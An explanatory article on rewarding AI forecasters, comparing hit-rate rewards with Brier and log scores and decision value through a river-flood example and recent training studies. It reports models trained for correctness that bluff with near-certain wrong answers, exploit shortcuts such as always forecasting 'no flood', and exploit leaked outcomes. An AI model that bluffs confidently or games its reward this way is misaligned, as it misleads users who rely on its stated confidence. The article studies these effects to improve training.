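# Rewarding AI forecasters for hit rate or for the expected value of decisions

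## Forecasts, scores and decisions: a worked example

A probability forecast assigns a number between 0 and 1 to an event that may or may not happen, such as a 30% chance of flooding tomorrow or a 5% chance that a government falls before March. Weather services have issued such forecasts for decades. More recently, researchers have begun to ask large language models for them, typically by giving a model a question and some news articles and having it reason before it states a probability. Developers can also train a model to forecast better by using a reward, a number that a program computes from the forecast and the eventual outcome. They can choose to reward the model for picking the outcome that came true, for stating probabilities that do well under a scoring rule (a formula that turns a probability and an outcome into a score), or for the results of decisions that someone makes using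 the forecast.

The choice of reward matters because training pushes a model towards whatever earns the most reward. Some rewards encourage overconfidence, which means stating probabilities closer to 0 or 1 than the evidence supports. Others encourage hedging, which means drifting towards the middle or the long-run average, or giving no real answer. Neither helps someone decide whether to put out sandbags.

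### Three forecasters and a river

A town sits beside a river. On half of all days the true risk of a flood is 30%, and on the other half it is 2%, so floods occur on 16% of days. Each morning the town can put up barriers at a cost of 10. A flood costs the town 100 if the barriers are down and does no damage if they are up. If the chance of a flood is $p$, leaving the barriers down costs $100p$ on average, while putting them up costs 10 whether or not there is a flood. Putting them up is therefore cheaper on average when $p$ is above 10%, which is the town's decision threshold.

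Suppose the town can hire one of three forecasters. An informed forecaster states the true risk each day, either 30% or 2%. A complacent forecaster always says "no flood", which amounts to 0%. A base-rate forecaster states the long-run average, 16%, every day. With the informed forecaster, the town protects on the risky days (cost 10) and goes unprotected on the others (average cost 2), for an average of 6 per day. With the complacent forecaster, it never protects and pays an average of 16. With the base-rate forecaster, it always protects, since 16% is above the threshold, and pays 10.

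| | Informed (30% or 2%) | Complacent (0%) | Base rate (16%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost per day | 6 | 16 | 10 |
| Hit rate | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.115 | 0.16 | 0.134 |
| Log score (higher is better) | −0.354 | −∞ | −0.440 |
| Expected calibration error (lower is better) | 0 | 0.16 | 0 |
| AUC (higher is better) | 0.76 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The hit rate, also called accuracy, is the share of forecasts whose most likely outcome came true. None of the three ever gives a flood a probability above 50%, so they all count as forecasting "no flood" every day and are right 84% of the time. Language models are commonly graded with the same 50% cutoff. *FutureWorld* (2026), a system that trains forecasting agents on live questions, counts a probability of 0.5 as a prediction that the event will happen, though it also reports a probability score.

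A forecaster with a lower hit rate can lead to better decisions. An alarmist who announces "flood" on every day with a 30% chance of flooding and "no flood" on every day with a 2% chance is right on only 64% of days. Yet a town that acts on these forecasts pays 6, the same as with the informed forecaster.

Something close to this happened in 1884, when J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published the results of 2,803 experimental tornado forecasts, 96.6% of them correct. As Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, recounts, G. K. Gilbert replied within two months that someone who said "no tornado" every time would have reached 98.2%. But Finley's 100 tornado warnings included 28 of the 51 tornadoes. At the river town's prices, heeding them would have cost 1,000 for protection and 2,300 for the 23 missed tornadoes, 3,300 in all, against 5,100 for ignoring the danger. (Weather researchers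 often use "hit rate" for the share of actual events that got a warning, here 28 of 51, which is a different quantity.)

### Calibration, discrimination and the two main scores

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies: of the events to which a forecaster gives 30%, about 30% happen. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). In the version that Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, use, one sorts $N$ forecasts into ten bins by stated probability and computes

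$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\bar{y}_b - \bar{p}_b\right|,$$

where $n_b$ is the number of forecasts in bin $b$, $\bar{p}_b$ their average probability and $\bar{y}_b$ the share of those events that happened. The base-rate forecaster gets a perfect zero. Floods do come on 16% of the days that carry a 16% forecast, because those are all the days there are. The town still pays 4 a day more than it needs to, since a forecast that never changes cannot tell it when to leave the barriers in the shed.

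What the base-rate forecaster lacks is discrimination, the ability to separate events that happen from events that do not. A common measure is the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the chance that a randomly chosen flood day got a higher probability than a randomly chosen dry day, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUC} = P(p_{\text{flood}} > p_{\text{dry}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(p_{\text{flood}} = p_{\text{dry}}).$$

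Any constant forecast gets an AUC of 0.5, and the informed forecaster gets 0.76. AUC depends only on the order of the forecasts, so discrimination is not enough by itself either. If the informed forecaster divided every probability by five and stated 6% and 0.4%, the AUC would stay at 0.76, but no forecast would exceed the town's threshold and the town would pay 16.

The Brier score and the log score respond to both properties at once. With $y = 1$ if the event happens and $y = 0$ if not, they are

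$$\text{Brier} = (p-y)^2, \qquad \text{Log} = y\ln p + (1-y)\ln(1-p),$$

averaged over all forecasts. On a 30% day the informed forecaster's expected Brier score is $0.3 \times 0.7^2 + 0.7 \times 0.3^2 = 0.21$. On a 2% day it is 0.0196, and the average of the two is 0.115. Both scores are strictly proper, which Gneiting and Raftery (2004) define to mean that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the distribution it believes and nothing else. They differ most in how they treat certainty. A forecast of 0% costs at most 1 under the Brier score, but the log score is minus infinity the first time such an event occurs. In training, Turtel and colleagues therefore clip probabilities to between 0.001 and 0.999, which limits the worst log score to about −6.9. With that clipping the complacent forecaster would average about −1.1, still far behind the others.

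In the table, both scores rank the three forecasters in the same order as the town's costs do, but this agreement is not guaranteed. The alarmist's Brier score of 0.36 is by far the worst, yet the alarmist's advice serves this town perfectly. But in a town whose barriers cost 40, following that advice would cost 21 a day on average, compared with 16 for never protecting.

### The cost–loss model

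The town's problem is an example of what meteorologists call the cost–loss model. A user can pay $C$ for protection or risk a loss $L$. If the event has probability $q$, going unprotected costs $qL$ on average, so the user should pay for protection when $qL > C$, or $q > C/L$. Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, explain the rule with an example in which, as in the river town, protection costs one tenth of the loss, so the threshold is 10%.

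The idea dates back to at least 1884, when the philosopher C. S. Peirce, another of Finley's critics, gave a formula for the average profit per prediction. Allan Murphy thinks this may be the first analytical treatment of what weather forecasts are worth. According to *Anders Ångström and his early papers on probability forecasting*, a 1994 article by Liljas and Murphy, Ångström described users by the ratio of their protection cost to the value at risk in papers of 1919 and 1922. Murphy connected the model to probability scores in a 1966 note in the *Journal of Applied Meteorology*. Palmer and Richardson credit the note with showing that a skill score built on the Brier score equals the average value of the forecasts to users spread evenly over all cost–loss ratios.

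Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, turns the model into a measure of usefulness. Let $E_F$ be a user's average expense with the forecasts, $E_C$ the expense with only the long-run frequency $o$ to go on, and $E_P$ the expense with perfect foresight. The relative value is

$$V = \frac{E_C - E_F}{E_C - E_P}, \qquad E_C = \min(C,\, oL), \quad E_P = oC.$$

For the river town, $E_C$ is 10 and $E_P$ is 1.6. The informed forecaster therefore provides $4/8.4$, or 48%, of the value of a perfect one. The base-rate forecaster provides none, and the complacent one has a value of −71%, so the town would do better to rely on its flood records than on this forecaster.

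The value of a forecast depends on the user's costs and losses. Where protection costs 1 and the loss is 100, a user following either the informed forecaster or the base-rate forecaster puts up barriers every day, so knowing the true risk adds nothing. Richardson found the same dependence in forecasts from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Its single yes/no forecast of rain five days ahead gave users with a cost–loss ratio near 0.3 up to 40% of the value of perfect forecasts, but gave no benefit to users with ratios below 0.2 or above 0.6. Probabilities helped a much wider range of users, because each could choose their own threshold for acting. The few real ratios that Richardson collects are so low that none of these users would want probabilities converted to yes or no at 50%: 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.01 to 0.12 for fuelling aircraft, and 0.125 for gritting winter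 roads.

The model assumes that someone can put a number on every consequence and that the user cares only about average expense in the long run, and Richardson acknowledges both limits. The model still illustrates the distinction Murphy (1993) drew in *What is a good forecast?* between three kinds of goodness: consistency (the forecast matches what the forecaster believes), quality (the forecast matches what happens) and value (someone gains by using it). A high-quality forecast may have little value. One example, from the verification pages of CAWCR, an Australian weather research centre, is a forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which is nearly always right but of little use to anyone.

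### Being right often and gaining much

The example unrealistically assumes that every unprotected flood costs exactly 100, when the cost of real floods varies. Taleb and Tetlock (2013), in *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure*, distinguish bets with a yes/no payoff, which they call "binaries", from exposures whose payoff varies, which they call "vanilla". Whether a candidate wins an election is binary. A company's profit is vanilla, and one can correctly predict that the company will be profitable without knowing whether it will make one dollar or ten billion. Taleb and Tetlock note that a few observers in the early twentieth century saw that the great powers of Europe might go to war, but virtually no one foresaw that the war would kill some twenty million people.

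Taleb (2019), in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, describes a trader who predicts that the market will rise but bets that it will fall. The two positions are consistent. If there is a 70% chance of a 1% rise and a 30% chance of a 10% fall (numbers chosen for illustration), "up" is more likely to be correct, but the expected change is a loss of 2.3%. A forecaster rewarded for hit rate would learn to say "up", and a client who bought on that advice would lose money on average.

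The river town can run into the same problem. Suppose that floods on the 2% days come from a dam failure and cost 1,000 each. Expected damage on those days is then 20, twice the cost of the barriers, so protecting against such a flood is worthwhile whenever its probability is above 1%. A town that hires the informed forecaster but keeps its old 10% threshold now has an expected cost of 15 a day, while one that hires the base-rate forecaster and always protects pays 10. The informed forecaster's probabilities are still exactly right, but the town applies the wrong threshold to them because nobody told it how bad the floods would be.

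Taleb argues that the gap grows with fat-tailed quantities, where rare extremes account for much of the total. For a power-law tail with exponent $\alpha > 1$, the expected payoff from events beyond a high level $K$ approaches $\alpha/(\alpha-1)$ times the naive estimate, which multiplies $K$ by the probability of exceeding it. With $\alpha = 1.15$, a value Taleb uses for illustration, the naive estimate is too low by a factor of nearly eight. Taleb's conclusion that calibration in probabilities is an academic exercise outside narrow binary bets seems to go too far. The town with the dam needs both the 2% probability and the damage figure of 1,000, and anyone who pays to guard against a rare disaster relies on some probability for it, even if unstated. A forecaster could also approximate the whole range of outcomes by answering several yes/no questions, such as whether damage will exceed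 100 or 1,000. Taleb replies that matching an open-ended payoff exactly would take infinitely many such bets. A rough match is enough for many decisions, but it is least reliable above the highest level asked about, where the largest losses are.

### Training a model on questions with known answers

Reinforcement learning (RL) is training in which a model produces outputs, a program gives each a reward, and an update makes the higher-rewarded outputs more likely. A language model picks its words partly at random, so it can answer one question with several lines of reasoning and several final probabilities. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used RL method, compares these answers with each other. Suppose a model answers the flood question four times on a 30% day, with 10%, 20%, 30% and 60%, and the day stays dry. With the negative Brier score as reward, the answers earn −0.01,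 −0.04, −0.09 and −0.36. GRPO subtracts the group average, −0.125, which leaves advantages of +0.115, +0.085, +0.035 and −0.235. The standard version also divides by the group's standard deviation, a step that Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) leave out in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*. The update then raises the probability of the text behind the first three answers and lowers that of the fourth. The 10% answer gains most that day, although the true risk was 30%. Had the river flooded, the 60% answer would have gained most. The 30% answer earns the highest average reward over many such days, which is why this kind of training needs thousands of questions. Turtel and colleagues began with 10,000 from the prediction market Polymarket.

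The reward requires a known outcome, so most training asks about past events as if they were still to come. One question in the 2026 study asked whether the Trump administration would announce an end to its 50% tariffs on Indian imports before March 1, 2026. The model could use only articles published by January 15, and the answer was determined from later ones. If later information leaks to the model, a forecast of 0% or 100% earns the highest reward, and training encourages a certainty that no real forecast can justify. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, distinguish leakage through the material a model receives from leakage through the text on which it was first trained. The second kind is hard to detect from outside. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) points out that a model that has read the commentary of 2021 and 2022 can take a 2021 statement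 from the US central bank and remember that inflation rose instead of inferring it. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, argue that leakage in its many forms makes published results hard to trust. The Polymarket study took several precautions. Every test forecast was dated after the last training question had resolved, and a second model looked for news items that revealed the future. The study also dropped test questions that had closed before their scheduled date, because if "will this happen by December?" closes in June, the event has probably happened. It showed the model each training question only once, because on a second pass the model could learn the outcomes themselves. *FutureWorld* avoids much of the problem by asking about events that have not happened yet, but it has to wait for each outcome before it can give a reward.

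## Rewarding only correct answers

A binary correctness reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, whatever confidence the model stated. Developers commonly use it to train models on mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer. On forecasting questions, it trains a model to maximize its hit rate.

Suppose a question has $K$ possible answers. The model gives answer $k$ with probability $u_k$, and that answer is right with probability $q_k$. The expected reward is

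$$\mathbb{E}[R] = \sum_{k=1}^{K} u_k q_k.$$

The expected reward is linear in the model's probabilities. Each percentage point on answer $k$ adds $0.01\,q_k$, where $q_k$ is the probability that answer $k$ is correct, however many points are already there. Moving a point from a less likely answer to a more likely one therefore always raises the expected reward, so the best policy puts all the probability on the most likely answer. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026) use this result in *Beyond Outcome Rewards* to explain why training on correctness can make a model overconfident.

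On a day with a 30% flood risk, a model that answers "flood" with probability $u$ has an expected reward of $0.3u + 0.7(1-u) = 0.7 - 0.4u$, which is highest at $u = 0$. If it answered "flood" on three such days out of ten, to match the true risk, it would be right 58% of the time, compared with 70% if it always answered "no flood". "No flood" is also the best answer on the 2% days, so training that reaches the optimum produces the river town's complacent forecaster. Even if an event has a 51% chance, the best policy is to answer "yes" every time, although "no" would be right almost as often.

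### Confidence that earns nothing

The $u_k$ above are the probabilities with which the model produces each answer. A confidence that the model writes beside its answer, such as "no flood, 70% sure", is a separate output, and the reward affects it differently. In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe a reward by two functions of the stated confidence $c$, $f(c)$ for a right answer and $g(c)$ for a wrong one. If the answer is right with probability $p$, the expected reward is $p\,f(c) + (1-p)\,g(c)$. With $f = 1$ and $g = 0$, the expected reward is $p$ whatever the value of $c$, so stating any confidence is as good as stating the true probability.

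The stated confidence can therefore drift. A training update raises the probability of a whole response, including any confidence stated in it. If the confidently worded answers to a question happen to be right slightly more often than the others, the update makes confident wording more common, and the reward doesn't penalize that wording on questions where it is unwarranted. Tan and colleagues place the correctness reward at the overconfident end of a spectrum because it is the limit of a family of rewards that penalize overconfidence less and less. By their definition, though, it has no bias in either direction, because it penalizes neither overconfidence nor underconfidence.

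In a mixed case, the model states a probability and a program grades it with a 50% cutoff. If the four answers to the flood question are again 10%, 20%, 30% and 60%, and the day stays dry, the first three earn 1 each and the last earns 0. Subtracting the average gives the first three an advantage of +0.25 each and the 60% answer an advantage of −0.75. Over many days with a 30% chance of flooding, training pushes the forecasts below 50% but doesn't favor 30% over 10%, because both get the same reward. The informed and the complacent forecasters have the same hit rate, so a model trained this way could end up like either.

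### Guessing and "I don't know"

Many questions also allow the answer "I don't know." Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that right-or-wrong grading discourages this answer and so helps confident falsehoods persist. "I don't know" earns 0. At least one of the possible specific answers must be correct, so at least one has a nonzero chance of being right and therefore a higher expected score than abstaining, however little the model knows. The incentive to guess is far stronger on a yes/no question, where a coin flip has an expected score of 1/2, than on a stranger's birthday, where a random guess has an expected score of about 1/365.

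Kalai, an OpenAI researcher, and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates. They compare models that guess like this to students who bluff in exams, and point out that developers choose models and training methods largely by exam-like scores. Nine of the ten influential benchmarks they reviewed gave no credit for "I don't know".

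The journal version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), adds an experiment with four leading models and SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Each model answered each question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they did not.

| | Accuracy, always as answered | Accuracy, abstaining on disagreement | Right minus wrong, as answered | Right minus wrong, abstaining |
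|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

For Gemini 3 Pro, the procedure cut wrong answers from 28% of questions to 9%, yet its accuracy fell by ten points. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the procedure for all four models. One who subtracted a point for each error would adopt it for all four. (Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question, so that a model can tell when a guess is worthwhile.)

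The experiment demonstrates the incentive clearly, but it used finished models and did no training, so it cannot show how much of their bluffing came from correctness rewards. Kalai and colleagues themselves trace part of the problem to the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict text, where some errors are unavoidable even if every training document is true.

### What training did to the answer probabilities

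Gao and colleagues trained four small models, with 0.6 to 3.8 billion parameters, to compare a correctness reward with the Brier score. They used MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge with up to ten options per question. Each model wrote brief reasoning, and when it reached the marker "Answer:", the researchers recorded the probability it gave to each option letter. They took the most probable letter as the model's answer and that letter's probability as its confidence.

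In one arm of the study, GRPO drew a letter from these probabilities and rewarded the reasoning and the letter if the letter was right. In the other, the researchers applied the Brier score to the whole set of probabilities and adjusted the model directly to improve that score. They call this method post-rationale distribution optimization. Both arms trained for 400 steps with four lines of reasoning per question, and the final test had 1,000 new questions.

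The models trained for correctness gave at least 99% confidence to between 60.6% and 68.5% of their wrong answers, so a user would have learned very little from seeing 99% beside one of their answers. Models trained with the Brier objective gave that much confidence to between 0.3% and 1.2% of their wrong answers.

The two arms differ in more than the reward, because the Brier arm adjusts every option's probability directly while GRPO learns only from the letter it sampled. To separate the two explanations, Gao and colleagues trained further models with the score $2u_y - 1$, where $u_y$ is the probability on the correct option. This score also adjusts the probabilities directly, but its expected value is linear, like that of the correctness reward. It too produced extreme confidence. On the two smallest models and two tasks, the Brier objective ranked answers better in three of the four combinations,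 with no clear difference in accuracy. These results are fairly good evidence that linearity causes the extreme confidence.

The models were already overconfident before this training. For the smallest, Qwen3-0.6B, the expected calibration error was 0.448 at the start, 0.614 after correctness training and 0.120 after Brier training. For Qwen3-1.7B it was 0.529 at the start and 0.531 after correctness training, so the reward left its poor calibration almost unchanged. Each MMLU-Pro question also has a fixed answer, so a model that knew every answer would do best under either reward by answering with certainty. The rewards led to different results because these models could not work out many of the answers. The difference between the rewards should matter more in forecasting, where even a perfect forecaster sometimes faces a risk that really is 30%.

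### Repairing the confidence afterwards

An obvious response is to train for correctness and fix the confidence later. The standard tool is temperature scaling. A model computes a raw score $z_k$ for each option and turns the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling first divides every score by a constant $T$:

$$u_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

A $T$ above 1 moves the probabilities closer together. Its value is chosen to give the best log score on questions set aside for tuning it. The correctness-trained Qwen3-0.6B needed a $T$ of about 8.6, which cut its calibration error from 0.614 to 0.044 and appears to fix the problem completely.

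The ranking of the model's answers by confidence stayed poor after scaling, however. With two options, a $T$ of 8.6 turns 99.9% into 69% and 99% into 63%, which lowers both confidences but keeps their order. With more than two options the order can change, because each confidence also depends on how the remaining probability is spread, but in this study it changed little. Gao and colleagues measured ranking by sorting the answers from most to least confident, computing the error rate among the top one, the top two and so on, and averaging these rates. After scaling, the correctness-trained model scored 0.605 and the Brier-trained model 0.444, where lower is better. Random ordering would have given the correctness-trained model about 0.68, its overall error rate, so ranking by its confidence was only slightly better than random.

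This matters to anyone who wants to rely on some answers and refer the rest to a person. If at most one in five answers could be wrong, the correctness-trained Qwen3-0.6B could answer only 0.4% of the questions, even with the confidence cutoff chosen in hindsight. The Brier-trained version could answer 12.7%. In a more realistic test, the researchers looked for a cutoff on separate questions and required statistical assurance that the error rate would stay below 20%. They found one for ten of the twelve Brier-trained runs and none of the twelve correctness-trained runs.

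The same limit applies in the river town, where temperature scaling can turn a forecaster that predicts 1% every day into the base-rate forecaster but never into the informed one.

### What the reward does well

The correctness reward is simple, and it can teach a model to solve problems it rarely solved before. Levy (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, describes a hard question on which a model produces 31 wrong solutions and one right one. Under standard GRPO, the right solution gets an advantage of about +5.6 and each wrong one about −0.18. The update strongly reinforces the reasoning that worked, without anyone having to write it out for the model. This rewards exploration, at least until all the attempts at a question agree and earn the same reward, which leaves no difference to learn from.

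Rewarding only correct answers can raise accuracy substantially. In development runs by Gao and colleagues, this correctness training raised Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy at judging proposed answers to school mathematics problems from 65% to 83%. In the final comparison on this task, with five runs each, accuracy was 81.4% with correctness training and 79.4% with the Brier objective. This advantage did not extend to MMLU-Pro, where the Brier objective scored 2.6 to 4.1 points higher. The advantage on the mathematics task may not come from the reward, because the Brier training also differed in not rewarding the reasoning and in penalizing departures from the original model's reasoning. Without that penalty, Brier training reached 83.0%.

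Tan and colleagues note that training for calibration alone can reduce accuracy, and that a badly designed reward can reward a model for deliberately giving a wrong answer with low confidence. A correctness reward never favors a wrong answer, so methods such as RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards) keep it and add a second term for the stated confidence.

Some users also need to know only the most likely outcome. If a false alarm and a missed event are equally bad for them, their decision threshold is 50% and their loss from imperfect forecasts is proportional to the share that are wrong, so hit rate is the right measure to train on. This does not apply to the river town, whose threshold is only 10%.

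### When luck decides the reward

Rewarding only correct answers works best where bad reasoning seldom reaches the right answer. A muddled solution to a mathematics problem will usually end in the wrong number, but a coin flip will answer a yes/no forecasting question correctly half the time.

Suppose sound reasoning picks the right side of a question 70% of the time and careless reasoning does no better than a coin flip. By a rough calculation, it takes about 45 questions for the average gap between their hit rates to reach twice its standard error. If sound reasoning is right only 55% of the time, as on close political or financial questions, it takes about 800. With fewer questions, much of what training reinforces is luck. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) warns that rewards based only on outcomes may also reinforce shortcuts. Always answering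 "no flood" in the river town is such a shortcut. One alternative is to grade the research and reasoning against a written list of criteria, though someone then has to decide what good forecasting looks like.

In a thesis, Levy tested how much random outcomes interfere with learning. Levy used school mathematics problems with answers between 25 and 75 and treated each answer as a percentage. If the answer was 40, a program drew "yes" with a 40% chance and "no" otherwise, and the model's reward depended on that draw alone. Levy compared this with training on the true answers and with training that rewarded only the correct format. The results were closer to training on the true answers with one set of random draws, but closer to format training with another, even though format training gave the model no information about the answers.

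The reward in this experiment was the squared error, so luck is a problem for probability scores as well. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that prolonged training on outcomes with a Brier-type reward can push forecasts towards 0% or 100%. Levy addressed the problem by replacing outcomes with Polymarket prices, which do not jump to 0 or 1 on a single draw. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way came closer to market prices than the much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But the test measured agreement with the market, which the training also rewarded, so it does not show whether the small model was better at predicting events.

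## Rewarding probabilities with proper scoring rules

A correctness reward is the same for a right answer whether the model assigned that answer a probability of 51% or 99%. Researchers who want a model to report the probability it actually assigns have mostly used one of two proper scoring rules as the reward, the Brier score or the log score.

### Why the believed probability scores best

Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability $q$ but states $p$. With the negative Brier score as reward, it earns $-(1-p)^2$ if the event happens and $-p^2$ if it does not. The expected reward is

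$$-q(1-p)^2-(1-q)p^2 = -q(1-q)-(p-q)^2.$$

The first term on the right does not depend on $p$, and the second is zero when $p = q$ and negative otherwise, so forecasters maximize their expected reward by stating their actual belief. On a day with a 30% flood risk, the expected reward is −0.21 for stating 30%, −0.25 for stating either 10% or 50%, and −0.30 for stating 0%. Small errors reduce the expected reward very little, by only 0.0025 for a forecast of 35%.

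With the log score, the expected reward is $q\ln p+(1-q)\ln(1-p)$. Its slope is

$$\frac{q}{p}-\frac{1-q}{1-p},$$

which is positive when $p$ is below $q$ and negative when $p$ is above it. The expected reward therefore rises until $p$ reaches $q$ and falls afterwards.

The two scores differ sharply in how they treat a confident forecast that fails.

| Stated probability | Brier penalty if the event happens | Brier penalty if it does not | Log penalty if the event happens | Log penalty if it does not |
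|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 2.30 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| 99.9% | 0.000001 | 0.998 | 0.001 | 6.91 |

The Brier penalty for a failed 99% forecast is 0.98, close to the maximum of 1 and not much more than the penalty for a failed 90% forecast. Under the log score, the penalty is twice that for a failed 90% forecast, and each additional nine (99.9%, 99.99%) adds another 2.3 without limit. If the true chance is 90%, a forecaster that says 99% raises its average penalty by about 9% under the Brier score and about 44% under the log score. The many other strictly proper rules differ in which errors they penalize most.

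### Turning a correctness reward into a proper one

A small change to the correctness reward also makes it proper. Let $u_k$ again be the probability with which a model gives answer $k$, and let $y_k$ be 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the others. Fan (2026), in *Beyond Sharpening*, splits the expected correctness reward, which is the probability $u_c$ on the correct answer $c$, into two parts:

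$$u_c=\tfrac12\Big[1-\sum_k(u_k-y_k)^2\Big]+\tfrac12\sum_k u_k^2.$$

The first part is half of a Brier score, written so that higher is better. The second is half the chance that two independent answers from the model match. This second part produces overconfidence because it grows whenever the model concentrates on one answer, right or wrong.

To remove it, one samples an answer and subtracts its probability from the 0/1 reward. Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026), in *Narrow Decision Models*, give the derivation and credit the observation to Anthony Maio, the developer of a small open model called eve-rlcd. The basic RL update multiplies the reward for a sampled answer by $\nabla\ln u_k$, the direction that makes this answer more likely. Averaged over the answers the model might sample, the update is

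$$\sum_k u_k\,(y_k-u_k)\,\nabla\ln u_k=\sum_k (y_k-u_k)\,\nabla u_k=-\tfrac12\,\nabla\sum_k (u_k-y_k)^2.$$

This is exactly half the update that would come from improving the Brier score directly.

Suppose the model answers "flood" with probability $u$ on a day with a 30% chance of flooding. The average reward is $0.3-u$ for "flood" and $0.7-(1-u)$, or $u-0.3$, for "no flood". If $u$ is 10%, "flood" earns +0.2 and "no flood" −0.2, so training makes "flood" more common. If $u$ is 50%, the signs reverse. At 30% both answers earn zero on average, so training leaves $u$ unchanged on average. Under the plain correctness reward, "no flood" has the higher average reward whatever $u$ is, so training keeps pushing $u$ towards zero.

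The update must treat the subtracted probability as a fixed number. If a programmer instead let it change with the model and maximized the average of the new reward, the best forecast on a day when the true probability is 30% would be 40%, which is hedging. Fan also warns that subtracting the group's average reward, as GRPO does, brings back some of the unwanted term unless the programmer corrects for it.

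The repair may also help a model learn, besides helping it state its confidence. Fan imagines a set of problems that a model cannot yet tell apart. The answer is A for 70% of them, and the other 30% contain a subtle condition that makes the answer B. Correctness training drives the model to answer A every time. If the model later becomes able to notice the condition, it still almost never answers B, so training has almost no B answers to reinforce. With the repaired reward, the model learns to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, and a user who takes the most common of several answers still gets A. So far Fan has tested this only in simulations. In one, the chance that at least one of 16 answers was right ended at 0.978 with the proposed training and 0.866 with GRPO.

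Sampling an answer is necessary when the only feedback is whether that answer was right. Antunes and colleagues, who work on routing court letters to the right legal office, note that sending a letter to one office shows whether that office was right but not which other one would have been. When the correct answer is known, they prefer to apply the score directly, because it has the same optimum without the noise from sampling. The outcome of a yes/no question shows whether each answer was right, and in the experiments below the model's final output is a probability or a whole distribution, so researchers can score the forecast itself. They still need RL because the model reasons, and sometimes searches, before making the forecast.

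### A 14-billion-parameter model against o1 and the market

In their Polymarket study, Turtel and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model. For each question, the model read news headlines from before the forecast date, reasoned, and stated a probability. The reward was the negative Brier score, and an answer with no readable probability received −1, the worst possible reward. In a second experiment, they added 100,000 questions that a language model had generated from news articles and other sources. They tested on 1,265 later Polymarket questions and counted a missing forecast as 50%.

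| | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Original 14B model | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| Trained with ReMax, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| Trained with modified GRPO | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

ReMax is an RL method that compares each reward with a learned estimate instead of a group average. Both trained versions in the table used all 110,000 questions. The ReMax version beat o1, a much larger model and one of the best at the time, by a statistically significant margin. ReMax trained on only the original 10,000 questions scored 0.199, close to o1's score, so the clear lead came with the extra questions and combined forecasts. The market scored far better than every model.

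The researchers also simulated trading. A Polymarket "yes" share pays $1 if the event happens, and its price serves as the market's probability. The simulation bought one "yes" share if the model's probability was above the price and one "no" share if it was below, paying an extra cent per share for costs. Over all the test questions, the ReMax version made a profit of $52 on $433 of purchases, a return of 12%. The modified GRPO version made $54 on $428, and o1 made $39.

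A model can make money against a market that forecasts better than it does, because its bets only need to win somewhat more often than the prices imply on the questions where the two disagree. Almost all the profit came from questions that the market priced between 40% and 60%, where the model's bets won 11.8 percentage points more often than the prices implied. When the market was confident, the model did no better than chance at betting against it.

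If the prices had been right and the questions independent, luck would typically have moved the total by about $14 in either direction, by a rough calculation from the market's Brier score. The $52 is hard to explain by luck alone, but luck alone could explain the $13 lead over o1. The average purchase cost 34 cents, so the model mostly bet on the side that the market priced as less likely. Any forecaster whose probabilities are closer to 50% than the prices are would do the same. The simulation ignored the effect of the model's own trades on prices, and the authors say that it is not an estimate of real financial returns.

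Training with a proper scoring rule did not always produce honest forecasts. With standard GRPO and no safeguards, 39.3% of forecasts fell below 10% or above 90%, many of them at exactly 0 or 1. Asked whether Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times in a press appearance, the model reasoned that the chance was "extremely low, almost zero" and then answered 0.000. The researchers attribute the extreme forecasts to GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which distorts the reward. Without that step, only 7.9% of forecasts were so extreme, but some of the reasoning turned into gibberish or switched between English and Chinese. Adding penalties for such text and for missing explanations reduced both problems.

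### Mantic's two training runs

*Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in March 2026, describes a run with a larger model. The forecasting company Mantic trained gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, on about 10,000 questions of the form "Will [event] occur before [date]?" Other AI agents had already researched each question and written up their findings. The model then described several scenarios for when the event would next happen, gave each a weight, and combined them into a probability distribution over dates. A program used this distribution to calculate the probability that the event would happen before the deadline. The reward was the Brier score, which made training steadier than the log score did. Mantic suspects this is because the Brier score cannot exceed 1, so a single very bad forecast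 has less influence on the update.

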